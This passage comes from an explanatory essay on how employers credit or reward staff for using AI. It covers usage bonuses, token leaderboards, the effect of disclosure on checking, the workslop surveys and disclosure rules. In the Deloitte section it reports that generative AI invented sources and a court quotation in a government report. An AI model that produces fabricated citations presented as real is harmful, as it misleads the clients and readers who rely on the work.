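These mistakes reduce the value of honesty. Suppose the analyst discloses that AI helped with the wording but forgets that it also suggested the three options she compared. If her manager finds out, he may treat her as if she had lied, and her standing drops from 80 to 60. If there is a one-in-five chance of that, her average standing after disclosing is 76, and disclosure is better than silence only if the chance that her silence would be exposed is above 60%, instead of 50%. She can lower the risk of forgetting by noting what the model does as she works, because a week later she may not remember whether she or the model suggested closing the Leeds office.

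## What happens when employers give credit for using AI?

Some employers now count AI use in a worker's favour when they decide bonuses, raises, ratings or promotions. In those firms the analyst could lose more by keeping quiet about the model than by mentioning it, and she might be tempted to exaggerate how much it helped her.

### From a bonus pot to the annual review

In 2025 the British law firm Shoosmiths offered its 1,500 staff £1 million to share if they used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, at least a million times between them in the financial year. According to The Irish Times' *It pays to use AI on the sly at work*, the chief executive said four uses per person per working day would easily be enough, and the firm promised to publish the count every month. Split equally, the money would come to about £670 each, for an average of about 670 prompts per person.

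Because the target was collective, no single lawyer's prompts did much to help reach it. One partner used Copilot 800 times in a month, and about a hundred people working at that rate could have earned the bonus for all 1,500. Individuals therefore had little reason to contribute, which is the free-rider problem Holmström described in teams, but they also had little reason to type pointless prompts. The scheme's main effect may have been to show staff that the firm approved of the tool.

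Larger employers have since begun assessing individual staff on their AI use. In April 2025 the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify published a memo announcing that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use, as Fortune (2025) reported. KPMG's head of AI for its global workforce said the firm would assess staff on its AI objectives in their 2026 reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* (2025). All applicants for promotion at Ring, Amazon's home-security business, must explain how they use AI, according to Burleigh's *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (2026).

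The evidence about Microsoft is weaker, since it comes from an internal email that Business Insider saw. *‘No Longer Optional’* (Davis, 2025) reports that the head of the company's developer division told managers in June 2025 to consider the use of internal AI tools in reviews. Butler and colleagues ran their code-review experiment at Microsoft a few months later. If some participants knew that their own managers counted AI use in their favour, that could be one reason they didn't mark anyone down for it.

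Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 staff, made AI use a condition of promotion to its leadership. *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the firm told associate directors and senior managers in an internal email that they would need "regular adoption" of AI, and that in February it began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins. Staff in 12 European countries and those on US federal contracts are exempt. Julie Sweet, the chief executive, confirmed the rule on a podcast, and *If you want to get promoted* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes her comparing it to a requirement to use a computer.

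Accenture aimed the rule at people like the analyst's manager. Executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade to use AI than junior staff. The Irish Times reports that two people familiar with Accenture's policy called some of the tools "broken slop generators". Before the rule, the firm could have spotted a bad tool from its low log-in figures. Now people will log in to bad tools too, because a promotion may depend on it.

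### No credit for time saved

At Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, managers consider AI when they rate staff in this winter's performance reviews. Tim Seamans, its vice president of AI acceleration, described the system to Stoller (2026) in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. About half of employees have set themselves "AI growth goals" to meet by the end of the year, such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). An employee who resists working this way would tend to be rated as under-delivering.

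Mimecast gives employees no credit for the time that AI saves or, Seamans says, for how much they use it. It wants to reward the value they create and how they rethink their work. Under this rule, the analyst who finished her report in an afternoon would get no credit for the three and a half days she saved, but she could get credit for what she did with them, such as taking on a second client. Time savings are easy to exaggerate and hard to verify, so ignoring them removes one temptation to lie. The rule is worse for people who do routine tasks and can improve only by doing them faster.

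Bonuses at Mimecast depend partly on company-wide results. The targets don't mention AI, though Seamans thinks they are almost impossible to meet without it. One employee can't easily fake company results but also has little influence on them, so this part of the bonus probably changes behaviour less than the review does.

Mimecast has AI agents that regularly report to managers on how much each employee uses AI and how efficiently they use tokens, and that pick out "champions" for praise on team calls. Measuring efficiency as well as volume should discourage waste. Even if the company wants managers to treat these reports as background, a manager who has read that an employee hardly uses AI will find it difficult to forget this when he writes her review, and she can probably guess that. Mimecast also gives bigger token allowances to people with higher certificates, and it raffled AirPods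 to get staff to sign up for training. Seamans offered no figures on whether any of this has improved the company's work.

### What managers in Singapore reward

A survey in Singapore suggests that many managers reward employees for how much they use AI. Nielsen Media Research ran it for monday.com, which sells software for organising work, and questioned 200 directors and senior managers at companies with 500 to more than 10,000 staff. According to AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), 63% said it had become harder to judge an employee's original contribution, the highest share in the seven countries surveyed, and 87% had already changed how they evaluate staff.

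| What leaders now value more | Of those who changed their evaluations | Of all 200 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| How well an employee prompts AI | 79% | about 69% |
| How often an employee uses AI | 75% | about 65% |
| Critical thinking | 63% | about 55% |

Chris Jordan, monday.com's country manager for Singapore, thinks it is sound to assess prompting skill but not to reward frequent AI use. He says rewarding frequency makes adoption figures look healthy while giving managers more AI output to check. He may be right, but the table is weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than it looks, because leaders could choose several answers, and those who didn't give critical thinking more weight may already have given it plenty.

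Half of the leaders spend more time than before reviewing and guiding their team's work, and 44% said that AI had lengthened their own working hours, compared with an average of 29% across the seven countries. The published figures don't show whether the leaders who reward frequent use are the ones with more to review. Jordan recommends making work traceable, so that people can see the brief, the decisions and the AI's contribution in one place, and Monday.com sells software for this.

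### Fifteen pence a prompt

Firms count prompts and log-ins because software records them automatically. Paying employees for these counts can do the same harm as paying teachers by test scores, because employees spend less time on work that nobody can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that an employer can end up worse off with such a bonus than with none, even when the rewarded activity is useful.

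Suppose the analyst has five hours a week to divide between trying AI on new tasks and checking what it produces. The first hour of trying new tasks is worth £60 to the firm, and each further hour is worth £10 less than the one before. The first hour of checking is worth £100, and each further hour is worth £20 less. She isn't paid extra for either, but she takes some pride in her work and wants a good reputation, so each hour feels worth a tenth as much to her as it is to the firm, or £10 for an hour worth £100. On a fixed salary, she therefore chooses the five hours that are worth most to the firm, three of checking and two of trying new tasks.

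Now the firm offers her 15p for every prompt. She types about 20 prompts in an hour of honest experimenting, so each hour earns her an extra £3. This raises the value she puts on the third hour of experimenting from £4 to £7. The third hour of checking is worth only £6 to her, so she spends that hour experimenting instead. If the firm raises the bonus to £1 a prompt, an hour of prompting earns her £20 and she stops checking altogether.

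| Bonus | Hours checking | Hours prompting | Value of the work | Cost of the bonus | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | £350 | £0 | £350 |
| 15p a prompt | 2 | 3 | £330 | £9 | £321 |
| £1 a prompt | 0 | 5 | £200 | £100 | £100 |
| 15p a prompt, with junk prompts | 0 | 5 | £0 | £90 | −£90 |

In the last row, she has noticed that the software counts every prompt equally. She can type 120 meaningless prompts in an hour and earn £18, which is better for her than any other use of the time. Even the small bonus is then a complete loss to the firm.

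The numbers are invented, and real people are more conscientious than the example assumes. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the numbers, as long as time is limited and she gets no reward for checking. Holmström and Milgrom advise employers who can't measure one part of a job to keep rewards for the other parts weak, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

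### Burning tokens

Meta provides an example of the last row. An employee there built a leaderboard of how many tokens each of the company's roughly 85,000 staff used, with titles such as "Token Legend" for the top users. In 30 days, staff used more than 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million each. The leading user averaged 281 billion, roughly 400 times as many. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $1.4 million. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that some employees kept AI agents working for hours just to raise their totals.

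Amazon staff did something similar, running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal ranking called KiroRank, according to a Financial Times account summarised by Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. They did this although no money was openly at stake and Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews. Several believed that managers watched the figures anyway. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce burning tokens to meet usage figures that they treat as targets.

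A token count is also an odd thing to reward, because tokens are a cost. An engineer who solves a problem with one careful prompt ranks below a colleague who runs ten agents on it and discards most of the results. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has defended heavy spending by saying that his best engineer uses tokens worth as much as the engineer's own salary and is five to ten times as productive. That may be true, but the engineer could be using so many tokens because he is skilled, and a weaker engineer wouldn't become five times as productive by spending as much.

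The Meta employee took down the leaderboard in April 2026, two days after the press reported it. Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, and told Fortune (2026) that the ranking was a test version and that the company discourages using token counts to measure developers' productivity. According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, a senior vice president said KiroRank's makers had meant well.

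Meta then changed its formal reviews too. It had made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation of all staff for 2026, and its performance system tracked engineers' token use among hundreds of other measures. At the start of September, two executives told engineers that managers would no longer judge anyone's impact by token counts or adoption dashboards, and should look at the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. This account comes from a memo obtained by The Information and described in Chinese by 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. Meta declined to comment. The executives also wrote that AI agents now help with 93% of code changes at the company. When nearly everybody uses AI, a manager learns almost nothing from knowing that a particular engineer does, so the measure Meta dropped had already lost most of its value.

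Counting AI use can also penalise people for taking leave, because they send no prompts while they are away. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it had used token-usage dashboards and activity data to help choose whom to lay off, without allowing for medical or family leave. About half of them had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving, according to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). Meta denies the claims and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. Women who are at work may lose out as well. At the Chinese company that Gai and colleagues studied, the median woman using the coding assistant sent about a third fewer prompts than the median man, so a bonus for each prompt would have paid her about a third less.

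### Exaggerating AI use

Performative AI use means using AI, or exaggerating how much you use it, to be seen as an AI user. Examples include running pointless tasks to climb a leaderboard and telling your boss that AI transformed your work when you used it only twice.

Visier, which sells software for analysing workforces, surveyed 1,000 American workers and published the results at the end of September 2026. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% admitted to exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, and 45% felt under pressure to use AI tools, even if they were confident with them. Asked about their concerns, 24% named losing their job, 13% higher expectations of their performance and 12% fewer chances to advance. Andrea Derler, who leads research at Visier, says that people are more likely to exaggerate if their employer has made AI compulsory or if they feel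 that it judges them on their use.

That explanation makes sense, and the leaderboards support it. But the workers were naming their concerns about AI in general, so the percentages don't show how many exaggerated because of each one. Firms with AI mandates may also employ more people who like to talk up their skills. The 48% combines exaggerated use with exaggerated expertise, and a person who overstates her knowledge of ChatGPT in a meeting has done something much milder than an engineer who leaves agents running overnight for no useful purpose.

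About half of workers exaggerate their AI use, and other surveys find that a similar share keep quiet about it. Some workers could be doing both. A worker can tell the head of her department that she uses AI for everything, because it makes her look up to date, but not mention it when she hands her manager a report, because she would lose credit for the work. If both behaviours are common, an employer that relies on what staff say may hear exaggerated claims about AI use in general and too little about which work involved it.

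### The case for paying people to use AI

Rewards for AI use still make sense if workers avoid a useful tool because they expect to lose credit. Suppose the analyst from the prompt example believes that each hour of visible AI use does £3 worth of damage to her reputation. This makes an hour of trying new things worth £3 less to her, so on a fixed salary she spends only one hour on it and four on checking, and the firm gets £340 of value instead of £350. A bonus of £3 an hour would cancel the penalty and restore the best division of her time. It would cost the firm £6 and add £10 of value.

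The gain is small, and it disappears if she types junk. The firm would also have to know how large the penalty is, because too big a bonus draws her away from checking. The calculation does show that a reward can correct an existing distortion, but the same reward creates one in a firm where nobody minds AI.

A second argument for rewarding AI use is that people who try a new tool are often slower at first and bear that loss themselves, while the firm gets much of the later benefit. The cutters in Sialkot resisted the new die for a similar reason, and a single payment of about a month's earnings persuaded some of them to use it. Gil Luria, a technology analyst who worries about token rankings, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. On this argument, though, the payment should be temporary, because once people know how to use the tool, a bonus for using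 it only gets them to use it more.

Cathy Yang and David Restrepo Amariles, who ran the experiment with managers at a consulting firm, argue thirdly that rewards encourage people to disclose AI use they would otherwise hide. Managers gave analysts less credit for their hours when they knew the analysts had used ChatGPT, so Yang and Restrepo Amariles think employers should offer something in return for disclosure. Restrepo Amariles told the Financial Times that the Shoosmiths bonus was "a very smart incentive" because people had to report their prompts. It also gave lawyers a reason to use the firm's own tool instead of a personal account, where a client's confidential papers might leak. Shoosmiths says it created the bonus to stay competitive. But a partner reading an associate's draft can't tell from a monthly total of prompts whether AI helped to write it.

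There seems to be no experiment on whether paying for AI use makes colleagues think better of the people who use it. Atlassian found almost no laziness penalty in teams that celebrate AI, which is encouraging, but those teams were not chosen at random. A rule aimed at senior staff, like Accenture's, might help the analyst more than a bonus would, since evaluators who use AI themselves have tended to be more lenient. Rewarding AI use could also backfire, because a manager who knows about the reward may suspect that the analyst used AI for the money.

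### Use, skill, results or shared methods

Employers can reward different things under the heading of AI, and a worker can earn each of them without doing the firm much good.

| What earns the reward | Example | How to earn it without helping the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Log-ins at Accenture, prompts at Shoosmiths | Open the tool, or type anything |
| Skill | Certificates at Mimecast | Pass the test and work as before |
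| Results | Company-wide bonuses at Mimecast, savings at Omnisend | Take credit for luck or for other people's work |
| Shared methods | Workflows that colleagues adopt at Omnisend | Persuade colleagues to adopt something that saves little |

Rewarding use is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat. It makes most sense for the few months when a tool is new and hardly anybody has tried it. Certificates are harder to fake, and a worker can earn one before she has a chance to use the skill. But recruiters in the hiring experiment gave a certificate only moderately more weight than a candidate's own claim of AI skills, which suggests they don't see it as strong evidence of skill.

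Omnisend, a marketing software company founded in Lithuania, tried games, videos and monthly "AI days", which produced plenty of activity but little change in the business. In 2026 it began offering raises of 2% to 4%, on top of the ordinary salary review, to staff who could show savings of time or money, better business results, or a way of using AI that colleagues had adopted. Lazzaro (2026), in *Reward or threat?*, reports that just over half of its 246 employees received a raise under the scheme in the first quarter.

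The finance team had aimed to automate 36% of one invoice process and reached as much as 85%, and everyone involved got the raise. This avoids having to decide who on the team deserved the credit, but it also rewards anyone who contributed little. Several engineers earned the raise by improving workflows that other teams then adopted. Because a raise lasts, unlike a bonus, it partly addresses the concern of workers who expect their employer to take back the gains from anything they reveal. But the amount is modest. On the analyst's salary of £4,000 a month, a 4% raise is £160, while she valued the ten free days she would lose to a doubled quota at £1,000.

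When employers reward shared methods, they have fairly good evidence that the methods work, which the other rewards lack. Colleagues spend their own time adopting a workflow, and most will drop it if it doesn't help. The reward also encourages people to share methods they otherwise have reason to keep private. If the analyst finds a good way to have a model compare a client's figures with last year's, keeping it to herself helps her stand out when the firm picks someone to promote. The reward suits some jobs less well, because people whose work is different every week have less to pass on. Omnisend found product managers hard to assess because their work varies and engineers carry out their plans.

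The company also could not say at the start what it expected to earn from the scheme. Its head of AI operations, Bernard Meyer, admitted in *This company is giving workers a raise for using AI* (Stoller, 2026) that he had no great answer. He pointed instead to the sales team, which used to follow up 20% of its leads within a day and now does so for nearly all of them with AI. The chief executive, Rytis Lauris, calls the effect of AI on the business "honestly really difficult" to measure. Each employee's manager decides whether to give the raise and how big it is. Under this scheme the analyst would have to show her manager exactly how she used the model, and he might be the one who thinks less of her report because she used it.

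## How does the allocation of credit affect the checking of AI output?

A manager who knows how the analyst used AI can also better decide what to check. Reviewers seldom have time to read everything closely, so they look hardest at the work they expect to contain mistakes. Whether AI drafted the work is one clue to where those mistakes might be, and reviewers lose it when workers hide their AI use to protect their credit.

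### Twenty documents and time for ten

Suppose a team produces 20 documents in a month. AI drafted ten, each with a 20% chance of containing a serious error. People wrote the other ten unaided, each with a 5% chance. On average there are 2.5 serious errors, two in the AI drafts and 0.5 in the rest. The reviewer has time to check ten documents and finds any error in a document he checks.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check ten of 20 documents. Ten are AI drafts, which contain two errors on average, and the other ten contain 0.5. If everyone labels their work honestly, he checks the AI drafts and catches 80% of the errors. If nobody does, he checks ten documents at random and catches 50%. If half of the AI users hide it, he checks the five labelled drafts and catches one error on average. His other five checks cover a third of the 15 unlabelled documents, so he catches a third of their 1.5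 errors. His total is then 1.5 errors, or 60%.

The first person to hide an AI draft lowers the share the most, from 80% to about 75%, because the reviewer gives up a certain check of a risky document for a random check among mostly safe ones. Workers have a reason to hide their AI use, since it makes a check less likely. When half of the AI users hide it, a hidden draft has a one-in-three chance of being checked, while a labelled draft is always checked. A check might save a worker from sending an error to a client, but it also shows her errors to the person who rates her.

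Labels still help if AI drafts are the more reliable ones, provided the reviewer knows it. Suppose the error rates are reversed, at 5% for AI drafts and 20% for documents that people wrote unaided. The reviewer should then spend his ten checks on the unaided documents, and he catches the same shares of errors as before. If he keeps checking AI drafts first out of habit, he catches fewer errors than he would by picking at random, and workers who hide their AI use improve his results.

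| AI users who hide it | AI drafts are riskier | AI drafts are safer and the reviewer knows | AI drafts are safer but he checks them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Half | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A firm that wants to label AI-assisted work also needs to know its own error rates, which it could learn by checking a few randomly chosen documents of each kind every month. Labels stop helping once AI has drafted nearly everything, unless they describe what the AI did.

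When AI-assisted work isn't labelled, reviewers have to guess which work involved AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, warns that obvious AI code then gets extra review while plausible AI code passes as ordinary work. The consulting managers who couldn't pick out the ChatGPT briefs would have had the same trouble. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), 60 of 118 AI policies in open-source software projects require contributors to disclose AI help so that reviewers can verify their code more effectively.

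### Do reviewers look harder, or only think less of the author?

The example assumes that a reviewer who sees an AI label checks the document. The reviewer might instead think less of the document and its author without checking any more carefully. Code review is the best setting for telling these reactions apart, because researchers can plant bugs and see whether reviewers find them.

The clearest evidence that people check code harder when they know AI wrote it comes from a laboratory study. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 students to find and fix bugs in code that GitHub Copilot had written, and told only half of them its source. The informed students fixed 58% of the bugs, reported more effort and spent about 23% longer looking. The others fixed 45%, and 11 of those 14 never realised that AI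 had written the code. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Participants also called some of the 2024 tool's mistakes ridiculous. Current models make subtler mistakes, and knowing that AI wrote the code may not help people find them.

Many practitioners in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the experiment showed only that they had looked at it for longer. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't count how many each person found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The label did change what some participants looked for. Those who trusted AI checked style and consistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. A label can evidently also lead a reviewer to look less closely. One test manager, who expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people, gave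 the labelled code little attention unless there was time to spare.

Larger experiments have found less effect from labelling code as AI-written. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues distinguished accepting wrong revisions, a sign of carelessness, from rejecting correct ones, a sign of prejudice. The AI label had no detectable effect on either mistake, but people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. The label also had no detectable effect on the number of comments in Butler and colleagues' Microsoft experiment, though that is a crude measure of scrutiny. Some reviewers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the experiment the researchers began requiring at least one.

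| Experiment | Did the AI label make people look harder? | Did it make them judge more harshly? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 28 students | Yes, they fixed 58% of bugs instead of 45% | Not measured |
| Khojah and colleagues, 32 practitioners | They looked for longer but no more closely | Not measured |
| Singh and colleagues, 385 developers | No effect detected on accepting wrong revisions | No effect detected on rejecting correct ones |
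| Butler and colleagues, 447 engineers | No effect detected on the number of comments | No effect detected |
| Gai and colleagues, 1,026 engineers | Not measured | Yes for the author, hardly at all for the code |

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61% said they required more evidence before approving a change that AI had largely written. If they were still unsure, 44% would block such a change, compared with 19% for a person's. On GitHub, however, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. People's changes to the same projects were more likely to get a human reviewer.

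Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. Both findings could be right if people review some AI changes closely and others not at all. Neither finding establishes that the extra rounds prevent errors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies that count the defects found in AI-written changes after reviewers accept them.

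When AI drafts contain more errors, it is reasonable for a reviewer to check work labelled as AI-assisted more closely. Once he has checked it, the label should affect his rating much less. In the example, an AI draft has a 20% chance of containing a serious error before anyone checks it. Suppose the reviewer's check catches four in five of these errors. If he finds nothing, the chance that an error remains is 0.04 / 0.84, or 4.8%, slightly below the 5% for an unchecked document written without AI. A manager who has checked the analyst's draft and still marks it down as unreliable is counting the same risk twice. He may still think the draft is weaker evidence of her ability, but that is a separate judgment.

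In most offices, the person who checks the work also rates its author, so a label disclosing AI use can improve the checking but also lower the rating. A firm could separate the two jobs by showing the label to a colleague who checks the work and leaving it out of the author's appraisal.

### Who has a reason to check?

The analyst has the first and usually the best chance to catch an error, because she knows what she asked the model for. Her manager never learns of the errors she corrects, but the experiments on credit and blame suggest that he will probably blame her in full if the client finds one she missed.

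Blame alone may not be enough to make an employee check AI output. Suppose an AI draft has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, and checking it would catch any such error but take effort she values at £20. If she lets an error through, there is a 30% chance that somebody traces it to her, which would cost her the equivalent of £300. Checking therefore saves her £18 on average, less than the £20 of effort, so she skips it. If an error costs the firm £2,000, the check would have saved it £400 on average.

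If her manager gave her credit worth £15 for every error she caught, checking would be worth £21 to her and she would do it. But to claim that credit, she has to tell him that the model made the error, which reveals that she used it. If he then takes £40 off her standing for using AI, she loses £25 by mentioning the catch. She therefore keeps quiet and gets no credit, so checking is again worth only £18 to her. A penalty for using AI can thus reduce checking in two ways, by leading workers to hide AI use from reviewers and by discouraging them from claiming credit for their own corrections.

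Yin, Su and Li's proof implies that better AI weakens her reason to check. If the chance of a serious error falls to 5%, checking saves her only £4.50 on average, though it is still worth £100 to the firm.

Labels could also make authors more careless, if they feel that a warning shifts responsibility to the reader. Suppose that AI users in the earlier example stop checking their drafts once they have labelled them, and the chance of a serious error doubles to 40%. A reviewer who checks all ten AI drafts catches every serious error in them, so no more errors get past him than before. If he has time to check only five documents, an average of 2.5 errors get past him instead of 1.5.

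Some Microsoft employees dislike this use of labels. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked employees what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of those who answered, 64% said the sender should read and verify the work before sending it. One asked, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" Fourteen specifically objected to notes asking the reader to verify AI-generated content, which they saw as handing over a job the sender should have done.

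Only 12% said that the sender should disclose using AI, and 5% rejected special disclosure or thought that people should have to justify not using AI. The question was open-ended, so these figures reflect what came to mind, not how many people would agree if asked directly. Still, far more people mentioned checking than disclosure.

Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That includes people who did so only once, for something trivial.

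### The reader's bill

When the sender doesn't check AI output, the receiver has to check it or pass the errors on. Of the Microsoft respondents, 19% complained about this transfer of work. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, gave the problem a popular name. It uses "workslop" for AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (quoted in Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025).

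BetterUp gives the sample as 1,150 full-time American desk workers, surveyed in August and September 2025, but its *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives it as 1,004. About 40% believed they had received workslop in the previous month. According to The Decoder, respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work content they received. It came most often from colleagues at the same level (40%), while 18% went from staff to managers and 16% from managers to staff.

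The survey's best-known estimate is that workslop costs a company with 10,000 staff $9 million a year. Respondents estimated that each case took them about two hours to deal with. Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* explains that the researchers used respondents' reported salaries to value this time at $186 a month for each affected employee. If 40% of the staff are affected, the total is $8.9 million a year, close to the published figure. If every employee were affected, as some accounts imply, it would be $22 million.

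The receiver would have spent most of those two hours on the work anyway. Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told the accountancy magazine AB that each case takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI, which is about a sixth of the total. On that estimate, AI costs the same company about $1.5 million a year, before counting any time that senders saved. If a sender saves an hour and the receiver loses 20 minutes, the firm gains 40 minutes. But the sender gets credit for being fast, and nobody credits the receiver for fixing the work.

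All of these are people's own estimates, and an irritated person may remember a bad document as taking longer than it did. Receivers also had to guess which work came from AI. They may have blamed AI for some waffle written by people, and good AI-assisted work probably went unnoticed. Choudhuri and colleagues, citing the original article and a 2026 paper by the same team, give similar figures. They report that 38% of desk workers had received workslop and estimated that it took them 3.4 hours a month. Even if the time estimates are wrong, it does seem common for people to receive work they think a colleague left to AI.

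BetterUp's summary of the findings calls them leadership problems and then immediately advertises the company's own platform. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, likewise call workslop "a failure of management" and not of the technology. Managers who demand AI use without giving people time to check the output probably do cause some workslop, but a company that sells coaching for managers would be expected to favour that explanation.

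People who send workslop also lose credit. Close to half of the respondents thought a colleague who sent it was less creative and reliable. This penalty is easier to defend than one for using AI, because the receiver has read the work and found it poor. It may also encourage people to check their work. But it falls only on senders whose work looks careless, so it misses those who send a fluent report containing a false figure.

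### Invented footnotes

The consulting firm Deloitte delivered one such report to the Australian government. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm, for about A$440,000, to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that some of the report's sources didn't exist. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had never written them. It gave another article the wrong title and used it to support a recommendation, although the article criticised part of the approach. Fortune (2025) reported that it also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge alerted the press. On 22 August the department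 received questions from a journalist and asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

Letters that the department later released under freedom of information law show that Deloitte staff apologised for badly transcribed references but didn't say that AI was the cause. On 2 September the firm told another department, Finance, that it had used generative AI to fill in and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI on the project, but only to analyse computer code. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

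Both the firm and its client therefore knew about AI in the technical part of the work, while the errors were in the footnotes. Whatever checks Deloitte made before delivery missed them. Formatting a reference is the kind of help that people barely count as a contribution, like correcting spelling in He and colleagues' experiment. A worker who thinks only about credit might reasonably not mention it, but a reviewer needs to know, because a language model that completes a citation can invent one. How much credit AI deserves for a task is a poor guide to how much checking the task needs.

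The department demanded that the firm refund the final instalment of its fee because of the errors, and a department spokesperson confirmed the refund to CFO Dive. The instalment was A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value. The released letters mention no consequences for any individual, and officials blacked out most of the names before releasing them.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a new review of the whole report. The firm corrected the references and the court case, and said that the report's findings and recommendations stood. It also amended the methods section to record the use of AI, but in its letter describing the changes it mentioned using AI only for the code analysis that the client had agreed to, not for the citations.

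Rudge could find the errors because the department had published the report and he knew the literature. The analyst's reports go only to her client, who may never check the footnotes.

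## What rules for disclosing AI use are organisations trying?

Deloitte had a policy on telling clients about AI, and its staff didn't follow it. How willingly people follow such a policy probably depends on how much they have to reveal and to whom. Some organisations don't ask workers to disclose anything. Others ask for a yes-or-no label, a statement of what the person and the AI each did, or a record that software keeps automatically.

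| What the worker provides | Who usually sees it, and when | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody, unless someone asks or finds out | Readers guess |
| A yes-or-no label | Everyone who receives the work, on delivery | More checking, less credit, or neither |
| A statement of who did what | Everyone who receives the work, on delivery | Checks on the parts where AI helped |
| An automatic record | Whoever can open the log, at any time | An audit, or a question at the annual review |

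### Rules that leave it to the worker

Without a rule, workers decide for themselves, and a vague rule may not change much. Hwang and colleagues collected AI policies from freelancers' clients and asked 100 other freelancers what each policy allowed. The freelancers often misread the policies, especially those that permitted AI for "minor" or "major" tasks. All the clients considered generating ideas major, but many freelancers considered it minor if AI only helped with early brainstorming. Freelancers also considered drafting emails minor, but clients disagreed if the email was going to a customer.

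If the analyst's firm asks her to disclose only "major" AI use, she could honestly leave out that the model suggested the three options in her report, which may be what her manager most wants to know.

Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers volunteered their AI use more readily under policies that encouraged AI, whereas clients more often demanded disclosure under policies that discouraged or banned it. Strict policies therefore give freelancers a reason not to disclose what those clients want to know.

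### A line in the commit message

Disclosure is most routine in software development, where an engineer can add a line about AI to the commit message in a few seconds. IBM expected its developers to tag code they had written with its own AI assistant, but IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* reports that they were reluctant, some because they would be embarrassed if their peers knew. At Microsoft, a line about AI in the commit message had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the author, so some of this embarrassment may be unnecessary.

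Some tools disclose AI use automatically. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds a line naming Claude as co-author to the commits it writes unless the developer turns this off.

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and Android phones, tried a more informative tag. Contributors send changes, called patches, to maintainers, who accept or reject them. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), maintainers agreed in late 2025 that a person must be responsible for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the agreement, promised to document it but not to enforce it.

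The written rule came out with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026. It barred AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. It also required contributors who used AI to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. In March, Jonathan Corbet proposed adding a reminder to the project's main instructions because they didn't mention the new requirement (*docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, 2026).

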